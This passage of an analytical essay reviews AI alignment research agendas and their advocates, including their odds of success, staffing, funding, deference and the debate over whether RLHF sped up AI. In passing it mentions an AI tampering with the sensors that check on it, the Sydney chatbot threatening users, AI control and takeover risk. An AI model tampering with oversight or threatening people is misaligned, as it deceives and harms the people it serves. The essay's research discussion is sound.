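MIRI's staff did not all share this pessimism. In a survey about a year before the post, five of its researchers put the chance that AI would turn out badly at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Yudkowsky later told a TED audience, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, "I consider myself to have failed."

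By 2020 MIRI's leaders were clearly not overconfident about their own success, but they were very confident that others would fail. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's basic ideas were all wrong and that Olah would achieve far too little, far too late, though he admired both for working on something that mattered. Such confidence can also keep people on a failing agenda, because nothing else looks worth switching to.

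### Interpretability and debate

Olah warned in 2023 that his safety hopes might not work out. He also treated the difficulty of the wider problem as an open question. Hubinger reproduces a graph in which Olah showed several distributions over how hard AI safety could be.

Nanda's view changed more visibly. In July 2025 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. 80,000 Hours summarised the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He had apparently thought the ambitious version unlikely to succeed even while promoting it. He gave the interview more than four months before Google DeepMind announced his team's pivot.

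The newer goal has better odds but a smaller benefit, so the case for switching to it depends on the size of both. With invented numbers, a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 is worth 5 on average, while a 70% chance of a benefit of 7 is worth 4.9. The summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful. This would detect about 81% of them overall, and other safeguards would have to deal with the rest.

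In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao likewise treated full understanding as a gamble. A sympathetic commenter thought "promising" should mean that an agenda could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, an agenda can produce little for years and still be promising.

Irving and his co-founders have not published odds that debate will succeed. They described Resolution as a set of bets that could all fail, and wrote that they knew of no approach that was highly likely to succeed by itself.

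An organisation can have a fair chance of at least one success even if each of its bets will probably fail. With five independent bets at 15% each, that chance would be 56%. But Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, so its bets may fail together. If automation has a 50% chance of working, and each bet then has an independent 30% chance but no chance otherwise, each bet still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 42%.

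### Christiano's 10%

ARC's early statements about ELK were about the problem's importance, and ARC could have believed them while still expecting to fail. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of December 2021, called ELK central to alignment and part of a plan for solving alignment in the worst case.

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he estimated in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' labour obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, apply its methods to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour too rare to sample.

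His 10% estimate is lower than his confidence in the ideas behind it. He thought his first bet, that good explanations exist, was very likely to be right, and gave his second, that they are feasible to find, less than even odds. If those phrases mean 90% and 40%, the chance that both bets succeed is 36%. For the overall chance to be 10%, ARC would need about a 28% chance of doing everything else in time (0.36 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10).

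Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which amounts to a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover.

A 10% chance of success amounts to a 2% cut in the risk if, for example, success would remove 40% of the risk and ARC's present work deserves half the credit because others would otherwise have achieved half as much (0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02). This split is an illustration, not one Christiano published, and other splits give the same answer.

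| Share of the risk that success removes | Share of the credit for present work | Risk after ARC's work |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 19.6% |
| 80% | 25% | 19.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 19.6% |
| 40% | 10% | 19.92% |
| 10% | 50% | 19.9% |

Christiano also counted smaller benefits that do not require full success. If these provided a quarter of the reduction, the ambitious goals would need to provide only 0.3 percentage points.

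The credit column has the same problem that the critic of MIRI's 30% noticed. ARC's share could be close to nothing if another group would find the same methods soon enough, or if AI systems would find them without ARC's preparation. Christiano answers that any period people gain by slowing down will probably last months or years, and that researchers will spend much of it dealing with emergencies.

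The share of risk that success would remove is also uncertain. Christiano put the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and ARC's approach is meant mainly for that case. He also thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers would apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover, and he called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If half of the 20% risk came from poor application, and ARC's methods did not reduce that half, success would have to remove 80% of the other half to cut the total risk by 40%.

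One commenter thought no current alignment method had any chance of working on much stronger systems. If that were right, a backup would be more valuable, but Christiano's starting figure of 20% would be too low.

Time has become a larger concern since then. In Dwarkesh Patel's November interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If ARC cannot succeed that quickly, it would need a 15% chance in the remaining two-thirds of cases to keep a 10% chance overall. Faster AI could also speed up ARC's research, so the 10% may not need to fall. According to Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

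### Why they stayed

People may stay with an agenda because they expect it to succeed, because a long shot could bring a very large benefit, because they think every alternative will fail, or because the problem fascinates them. What would change their minds depends on their reasons.

Nanda is the closest to expecting success, but only since he adopted a more modest goal. Before that, he saw his work as a long shot in the ordinary sense, like Gao's. People who pursue an agenda as a long shot should leave it if the possible benefit shrinks or they find a better bet, but a year of poor results need not persuade them to leave.

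MIRI's leaders justified their work more by pointing to the failure of the alternatives. A discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* quotes Soares as being discouraged that nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts of the problem. Such neglect is a good reason to start working on those parts, but it does little to justify continuing with a particular method, since every available method may be bad. MIRI's leaders eventually drew that conclusion and turned to policy.

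Christiano is pursuing a long shot at ARC as a backup because he has doubts about the alternatives. Unlike Yudkowsky, though, he thinks current methods are more likely than not to be workable. Resolution's founders are pursuing several methods for a similar reason, but Irving's strong disagreement with Yudkowsky in August 2026 suggests that he is more hopeful about the field than about any one method.

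Olah gave the clearest defence of curiosity when he advised researchers to follow their taste instead of reasoning backwards from safety. The mathematician who first proved the FairBot result valued agent foundations mainly as enjoyable mathematics. Researchers with these motives have little reason to leave an agenda because it is unlikely to improve safety, though a funder may have reason to stop supporting it.

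### What would make them stop

MIRI stopped twice, in 2020 and 2024, which is strong evidence that its leaders could change their minds. But they did not publish beforehand what results would make them stop. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on its new research, along with disappointment about concrete results, and a year later it judged that progress too slow.

Gao's milestone is a model that people can interpret and that is as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He set no date for ending the work if he doesn't reach it. Resolution's founders plan to publicise any obstacles they find, so they can treat a negative result as a different kind of success. That makes them more likely to report bad news, but it leaves unclear when they would give up on debate.

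Christiano came closest to naming conditions for giving up his agenda. He forecast a significant chance that ARC would recognise a failure within 6 to 12 months, and he was ready to abandon methods that scale worse than training. But that standard applies to individual methods, so ARC could drop several and keep the agenda.

ARC soon had to drop one line of research. On 4 December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues) reported a counterexample to a stronger form of ARC's matching sampling principle. In this stronger form, ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling, not just as well.

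The difference is easiest to see by adding up errors. With *n* samples, the average squared error is proportional to 1/*n*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so sampling has an infinite cumulative error. ARC hoped that some mechanistic estimator would always have a finite cumulative error, and found such estimators for several kinds of problem. After about six months of work, just before ARC planned to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a case where no such estimator can exist. ARC verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean.

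ARC no longer gives this research priority, but Hilton and colleagues called the result only a small negative update on the original principle and the agenda as a whole. That is logically reasonable, since a method may match sampling without beating it. But ARC had hoped to use strictly beating sampling as a substitute for the missing definition of "mechanistic". Without that substitute, the principle remains hard to refute.

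### A belief that low odds do not touch

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth doubts that modest predictions show much openness to evidence. His impression from many conversations is that researchers insist their work is valuable, not that it will solve alignment. When he explained why an approach was inadequate, they usually acknowledged the problem but answered that the work might be part of a larger solution or a step towards something better. Wentworth objects that fitting into a larger solution is itself difficult, and that these researchers have not tried to make their work fit because they do not know what the solution would look like.

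Another researcher replied that this matched about half of their experience. They thought that many people working on convenient problems could eventually solve alignment together, but would take too long.

Some of what the champions and their colleagues have said fits Wentworth's description. Christiano gives ARC a 10% chance and still calls the next few years there an exceptional opportunity. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, the MIRI employee who defended the failed research push as the right bet also called agent foundations a "slam dunk" at the time. If nobody recorded the odds in advance, outsiders cannot distinguish a good bet that lost from a bad one.

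In ARC's December note, Hilton and colleagues admitted that their work on the failed conjecture had been a poor use of time, which is evidence against Wentworth's claim that researchers avoid such admissions. They wrote that spending about a person-year on it was a strategic mistake even given what they knew beforehand, because AI systems were predictably about to become good at such formal problems. Their admission covered only that project, not ARC's whole agenda. But Hilton (2025) had already drawn attention to criticism of the whole agenda by recommending Matolcsi's posts to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

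Public modesty may also be a poor guide to what people privately believe. In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky retold a story about the physicist Enrico Fermi, who called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi had invented the figure and would have said 1% if he had foreseen the reply. A champion who gives a 10% chance of success invites a similar suspicion, because they can use that figure both to justify the work and to excuse its failure.

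A single failure would not settle whether the figure was honest or accurate, because a project with a 10% chance of success fails 90% of the time and one with a 1% chance fails 99% of the time. Ten failures in a row would be more informative, since they would have a 35% probability if each project had a 10% chance and a 90% probability if each had a 1% chance, but few people complete ten research agendas. People can check one of Christiano's older forecasts. In a 2016 essay, he thought it plausible that large neural networks combined with reinforcement learning could reach human-level thinking, and he considers the essay a good description of AI in 2026. This supports his judgement about how AI would develop, but is little evidence of his chances of aligning it.

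His forecast about discovering failure is easier to check than his 10% chance of success, because the 12 months end in the summer of 2027. Suppose "significant" means that, if the agenda is going to fail, ARC has a 40% chance of recognising this by then. If ARC found no decisive obstacle, its chance of success should rise from 10% to about 16%.

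## How champions drew people, money and deference

To work out what the field lost when people joined a champion's agenda, we would need to know how many people each agenda attracted and what they would have worked on otherwise. Researchers have published rough headcounts, but nobody has data on the alternatives.

### Head counts

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 in other roles, such as governance. One reader thought the list behind these figures left out dozens of organisations.

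The annual inventory that Arb Research now publishes gives a range for each agenda.

| Agenda | Edition | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | 2025 | More than 500 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 2025 | 30–60 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation (weaker models supervise stronger ones) | 2025 | 2–20 |
| A small formal agenda pursued by Alex Altair and others | 2024 | 1–10 |

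These ranges are rough. The compilers spent about one hour on each entry in 2024, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and about two hours in 2025, according to Arb Research. Someone familiar with Altair's agenda commented on the 2024 edition that the true figure was about two people, averaged over the year. Arb Research's list for pragmatic interpretability includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom does such work full-time.

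The totals are also hard to reconcile. If more than 500 of the field's 600 technical staff worked on iterative alignment, fewer than 100 would be left for everything else. Arb Research more likely counted people at AI companies whom the other estimate left out.

Comparing one edition with the next is even less reliable. If an agenda's range went from 1–10 to 2–20, it could have grown from two people to 20 or shrunk from ten to two. The categories also change. Google DeepMind's team announced its pragmatic approach only in December 2025, so many of the people in that row would have counted as ordinary interpretability researchers a year earlier.

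Despite these problems, we can still conclude that champions did not leave the mainstream short of staff. Iterative alignment, which needs no champion, has at least eight times as many people as pragmatic interpretability. If champions crowded anything out, it was probably other small agendas, where a few people make a big difference. Resolution's agent foundations team, for example, has five members.

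Even exact head counts would not show whether an agenda had too many people, because the best number depends on the agenda's chance of success. In the example of ten researchers and two agendas, the best number on the less promising agenda B was four when its chance of success could reach 10%. If it could reach only 1%, putting four people on B would be slightly worse for the field than putting nobody there.

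### Where the money went

The best-documented source of new funding is the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had brought the total to £27 million by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners.

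More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers judged the full proposals. About one in 13 applications succeeded.

Many of the winners came from outside the field. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. Paying such people to work on alignment takes them away from economics or physics, so existing alignment agendas lose only money, not researchers.

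Coefficient Giving made a much more concentrated bet with its grant to Resolution. Even without the conditional part, that grant was about three times the Alignment Project's total funding. Because the project's first 60 grants had to fit within that total, they averaged at most £450,000, and the unconditional part of Resolution's grant could have paid for at least 180 grants of average size.

That comparison shows how much a funder gives up by backing one organisation, but it doesn't show that the funder chose badly. Resolution's money has to cover computing power and salaries for several years, and nobody knows whether Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent it on alignment. The high number of rejected applications could mean that good projects went without money, or that the reviewers found only about 60 worth funding.

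Champions also had some influence on funding. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at AISI when it launched the Alignment Project, a government fund that later helped pay for ARC's work. His interest in theory probably helped make the fund willing to support it, though nothing suggests that he steered grants to friends.

### Did the field defer to Olah?

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was changing course, Dan Hendrycks thanked Neel Nanda for writing about it, because most people pivot quietly. He urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, whom he called a close friend of the inner circle. Hendrycks thought anyone could have foreseen the outcome, and for that reason he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems.

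Deference reduces the number of independent judgements in a field. Suppose 101 researchers each have a 60% chance of judging an agenda correctly. If they think independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 60 of them copy one respected colleague, the majority will always agree with that colleague and will be right only 60% of the time, though the field will look just as confident.

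*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called mechanistic interpretability, Olah's agenda, probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. But the same post shows that people could respect a champion and still doubt his agenda. It praised Christiano's earlier ideas but dismissed his work on heuristic arguments, on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often with crude tricks.

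One good reply to Hendrycks is that the ambitious programme produced partial results that people found useful. Another is that Google DeepMind's team publicly changed course after its own test went badly, which a group that merely trusted a famous colleague would not do. These replies answer the claim that the work was worthless better than they answer the charge of deference, because people may join an agenda out of admiration for someone and only later learn to judge it for themselves.

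A commenter on Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* (2026) described a clearer case. The nonprofit Redwood Research developed AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The commenter thought many junior researchers copied this work without understanding Redwood's specific reasons for it, and that many of them wasted their time. In the commenter's view, small grants and training programmes had pushed them to start building by their third day, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading. On this account Redwood did nothing wrong, because people treated its choice of project as advice it had not given.

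### Why people drift to tractable problems

John Wentworth thinks the field has the opposite problem, too few people who stay with hard questions. He explained this in his 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, using two imaginary graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces small but tangible results and carries on. Funders can see Bob's results, but nobody can easily measure whether they will help anyone survive.

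This process can leave most of a field working on easy problems even if newcomers don't prefer them. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year half of those remaining on hard problems give up but only a tenth of those on easy ones do. After three years, about six people remain on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so 85% of those left are working on easy problems.

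Wentworth also thinks people avoid hard problems without noticing. A third character, Carol, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin and goes back to an easier version. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by arguing that the easier version is still useful or that future AI systems will deal with the rest.

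Wentworth blamed recruitment through student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He thought most of these recruits lacked the technical background to work out how to approach the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community mostly separate from the existing field.

If Wentworth is right, a champion of a hard problem corrects a bias. Research on debate offers some support, since most experiments after 2020 tested whether short debates help a judge, while Irving and Beth Barnes kept insisting on the harder question of obfuscated arguments. ARC's history fits his view less well, because a champion can drift too. ARC started with Carol's problem, a camera that a thief could fool, and now assumes it has a reliable detector of catastrophes. It may be building up to the hard case step by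 step, or it may have turned back as Carol did.

Critics thought Wentworth had overstated his case. One objected that no theoretical result rules out ELK or debate, and that people may give up on iterative work because it looks hard at the first obstacle. A later reviewer of the essay argued that much of what Wentworth calls "searching under the streetlight" is sensible, since people should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a well-known training programme.

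Leo Gao of OpenAI compared alignment with the history of AI. Linguists and computer vision researchers used to insist that neural networks had learned only the surface of language and that scaling them up was not progress towards intelligence. Their position became steadily harder to defend. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, and that a few people do good work anyway.

In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth answered that he was complaining about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and few people noticed the paper that showed how reliably language models improve with scale. Wentworth, the best-known critic of easy work, then largely exempted interpretability, Olah's agenda, which Hendrycks considers overrated. He thought it might plausibly solve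 the core problems if people had about ten times as much time as they seemed to have.

A champion who gives up can also do damage. Another participant, whom MIRI had once supported, wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed. Respect for MIRI had drawn people to the agenda, and now it led them to leave. MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people and tempted them to assume it was wrong, since they could do nothing if it was right.

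### Thinking in small improvements

Ngo made a related complaint in response to Google DeepMind's pivot. He thought a generation of safety researchers had come to think only about marginal improvements, such as how much one more person or one more low-effort measure would reduce the risk. Much of the field, he wrote, was no longer trying to do work that could solve alignment. He doubted that anyone could have planned the great scientific breakthroughs this way, since Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be good for, especially before he invented it.

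Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that some people do believe small steps can greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought many partial measures could add up to a lot. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven AI progress and created the danger.

Marginal thinking can favor long shots. In the example of ten researchers, it gives the tenth person on agenda A a reason to move to B. But it counts against an agenda that needs a critical mass, because each of the first few people would calculate that joining alone achieves nothing.

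Ngo may also be underestimating how ambitious practical work can be. One of the people he had criticised replied that he was making forecasts and plans to solve nearly all the problems, which hardly seemed marginal.

### From scalable oversight to ChatGPT

In August 2026 Ngo made a more serious charge in *What just happened?*, arguing that alignment researchers had helped speed up AI by doing commercially valuable work and calling it alignment. He had worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and wrote that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

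Ngo's central example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Around 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had three plans for scalable oversight: Irving's debate, Christiano's iterated amplification and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. All three needed models that could learn from human judgements, so the researchers began with RLHF. Ngo complains that, to a first approximation, they never took the next step.

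The work on RLHF led to products. OpenAI used the technique in InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. John Schulman's team there also built WebGPT, which could search the web and was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A researcher described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo remembers Schulman justifying WebGPT as alignment research because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls arguing at the time that this was obviously a bad reason.

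Irving played a similar part at DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby writes, in a passage Ngo quotes from his book about the company, that Irving's arrival from OpenAI tipped the balance there towards language models. In 2020 Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led the work on Sparrow, which used RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said that he had not expected such a simple method to work, and that a real chatbot needed it.

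Ngo thinks Christiano's reputation made this easier. Christiano had predicted that AI would improve gradually and that developers could reach human-level systems with known methods and no new insights into intelligence. Ngo considers both predictions largely vindicated. In his view, people took Christiano's success as a forecaster and his general thoughtfulness as evidence that OpenAI's research and strategy were sound, and Christiano did not correct them. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, only an endorsement of its safety team. He added that he and most alignment researchers at OpenAI had done no better, and that he singled out Christiano for having the most influence.

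Christiano's views were less convenient for OpenAI than his reputation was. He told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. But he disagreed privately, inside the company, so outsiders could easily assume that he approved of the whole strategy.

Wentworth had suggested another explanation in 2024. In his story, a chief executive called Sam meets two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's view rules out racing to build advanced AI, while Paul's can be stretched to permit it, so Sam makes a distorted version of Paul's view official policy. If something like this happened, the company's needs determined whose ideas became influential. If Christiano had stayed away, OpenAI might have found another respectable researcher to cite.

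### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended the work on RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He wrote that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong with the method later. He meant RLHF to remove this objection and prepare the way for better methods.

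He also thought a field should solve its simple problems first, because researchers who have built the basic method can see how it fails instead of only arguing about it. He had hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. He later judged both forecasts about 2.5 times too optimistic.

On whether RLHF sped up AI, Christiano argued that companies would have adopted it anyway once it was worth money, and that other training methods worked nearly as well. He compared making AI less useful in order to delay it with lobbying for a more painful tax system to turn the public against taxes.

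He also worried about an overhang, which builds up when AI could be much better than people realise. If developers discover this late, they catch up quickly, and everyone has less time to react. Ngo objected that people can defend almost any acceleration this way. One person speeds up algorithms because chip supply will limit progress later, another speeds up chip supply, and soon nothing is left to limit progress. A commenter answered that the argument was about how fast AI would progress at the dangerous stage, not when that stage would arrive. Starting earlier could still slow progress at that stage, because developers would reach it with fewer chips.

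Christiano later added a footnote guessing that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI from 2017 to 2020, though not among the top ten. He estimated that he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

### Habryka's rebuttal

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

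Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, that anyone could now talk to it directly, and that the public had not noticed how good such models already were. He thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

In the longer exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his estimate of $10 billion in extra investment was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building human-level AI than most investment does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact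 to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed more about whether somebody else would have developed RLHF. Christiano argued that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if people had argued forcefully that the work was speeding up AI. He also wrote that the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI. In fact DeepMind had used RLHF too, for Sparrow, but Irving, who led that work, had also come from OpenAI. Ngo argues more generally that alignment researchers told themselves others would do the work anyway, when many of those others were alignment researchers telling themselves the same thing.

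Two pieces of evidence bear on whether RLHF was necessary. The first is OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Barnes noted that the comparison probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because its training had fitted it to the people who judged it. The second is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023. Sydney appeared to have had ordinary training on conversations instead of RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next-best method did not produce a usable product. But his account of Sydney's training came from another forum user's guess, and Sydney, unlike ChatGPT, also searched the web.

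Christiano conceded two points that matter more than the number of weeks. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small models. He also thought the best argument that he had done harm rested less on RLHF than on safety researchers helping to train large language models in the first place. Irving had done so at two companies.

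### What nobody can know

Several readers told Ngo that he had not shown the acceleration was worse than the alternative. Sam Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight at Anthropic, wrote that he would have made the same choices as Christiano at each step. He said he would need to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse, but he was not convinced that they had. He also defended RLHF as good science. If a debate system gives better answers than an untrained model, the improvement may come from the human judgements and not from the debate, so researchers need RLHF for comparison.

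Another commenter, Lukas, objected that Ngo could not dismiss a whole way of working because of the harm it had done without estimating its size. The people Ngo criticised had never claimed that speeding up AI was harmless, only that other benefits outweighed the harm.

Ngo agreed that he could not calculate this and did not think anybody could. He had argued that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want should not have great power, not that faster AI was bad for the world. He also held that no one can trust calculations about hypothetical alternatives when the people making them have jobs and reputations at stake. He wanted the field to treat such arguments as rationalisation unless the person making them had shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising an employer. Lukas preferred a community in which people try to reason about consequences, even if they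 sometimes fool themselves.

Ngo's rule would be hard to apply fairly, because his own case depends on the same kind of comparison. Calling the work on RLHF a mistake assumes that something better would have happened without it. The rule makes more sense as a warning about which arguments to check most carefully. Christiano's post is a good one to check, since he was judging his own past work and, as Ngo points out, the original version did not mention ChatGPT.

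A reader showed Ngo that Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in the field, had praised a follow-up paper from Christiano's group at the time. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had expected a model's answers to get worse when developers train it too hard on predicted human preferences, and had measured the effect. Ngo said this exchange did move him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

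Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, pointed out that such judgements are biased, because work that speeds up AI leaves papers and products for others to argue about, while hardly anyone gives credit for a step that a researcher decided not to take. In early 2023 his group saw several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write down their thoughts. The group published none of them and went on studying how agents can be made up of other agents. For the next few years it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit thought the group would probably have become larger, richer and better known if it had pursued those ideas.

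## Agendas that lost their advocate or never gained a following

Kulveit's group continued its research despite trouble raising money. Other alignment researchers stopped working on agendas they had started, and their explanations give some idea of what might have happened to debate if Irving had lost interest.

### Iterated amplification

Around 2018, alignment researchers discussed Christiano's iterated amplification far more than debate, according to *What just happened?*. The method starts with a model that imitates one careful person answering questions. The person answers a harder question by splitting it into, say, three parts and giving each part to a copy of the model. Developers train a second model to produce the combined answer directly. The person then uses copies of the second model to answer still harder questions, and the process repeats. After ten rounds of three-way splits,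 one model would be imitating a team that had split one question into 59,049 smaller ones.

Christiano hoped that if imitating a careful person was safe, a system built from copies of the imitator could be much more capable and still safe. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that he could see no concrete version in which the whole scheme worked. He thought Christiano's answer to one difficulty made others worse. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that the hard part of the problem is hidden in the interactions between the copies.

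Translation was one of the hard cases for amplification. Suppose people who know only English have to supervise a translation from another language. A model can learn that language from millions of documents, but the people cannot work out what its words mean by splitting the question into parts. They could try to split up the learning, with each copy of the model studying some of the documents. Christiano concluded that the intermediate results would then be too large for a model to memorise and would take too much computation to work out again for every question.

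Paul Christiano later recalled that until mid-2017 he had thought amplification might work without too many big changes, but that by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* still described him as relatively optimistic about it. In 2020 he wrote that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough on its own.

When Christiano went back to theory in 2021, he said that it was not obvious amplification must fail and that nobody had written up a clean argument against it. He also saw no sharp line between making big changes to an algorithm and inventing a new one. ELK came out of a problem that amplification had left unsolved, which is that a model may know things people cannot reach by reasoning step by step.

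### Factored cognition at Ought

Amplification assumes that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it among workers who each see only a small part. The nonprofit Ought called this factored cognition and set out to test it. Language models were still too weak in 2018 and 2019, so people stood in for them. Ought's leaders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, recalled in Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research* that one participant would read a whole text, playing the role of a powerful AI, and another would read much less and have to judge the first one's work.

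Ought (2020) described an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge then saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

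The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two-level arguments and a scoring rule that the researchers fitted to the data afterwards, the method accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. It classified about 69% of the claims correctly, compared with about 51% for rejecting every claim.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended on how Ought combined their estimates. A rule based on the lowest estimates did best.

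| Estimate used for each step | Passes if above | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Some mistakes came from the format. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it were ones where the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread through the review, so no short quotation could show it.

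Ought hoped that larger arguments would work better, but its rule that every step must pass made this difficult. If judges accept a sound step 95% of the time and err independently, a sound four-step argument would pass 81% of the time, but a sound 40-step argument would pass only 13%. Ought would have needed much more reliable judges or a less strict rule.

Ought wrapped up these experiments at the end of 2019 without waiting for an answer, and built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. In October 2020, Ought (2020) still listed factored cognition among "yet unproven approaches", along with debate. Byun told Latent Space that both leaders were product people at heart and that a product could help people more directly than research that someone else had to apply. Stuhlmüller saw more continuity, saying they could have run the same experiments with models in 2017 if good enough ones had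 existed.

Elicit became a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold the intellectual property to a new company. Most of Ought's staff had joined the company, which had raised $9 million. Christiano was one of the three board members who approved the sale. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

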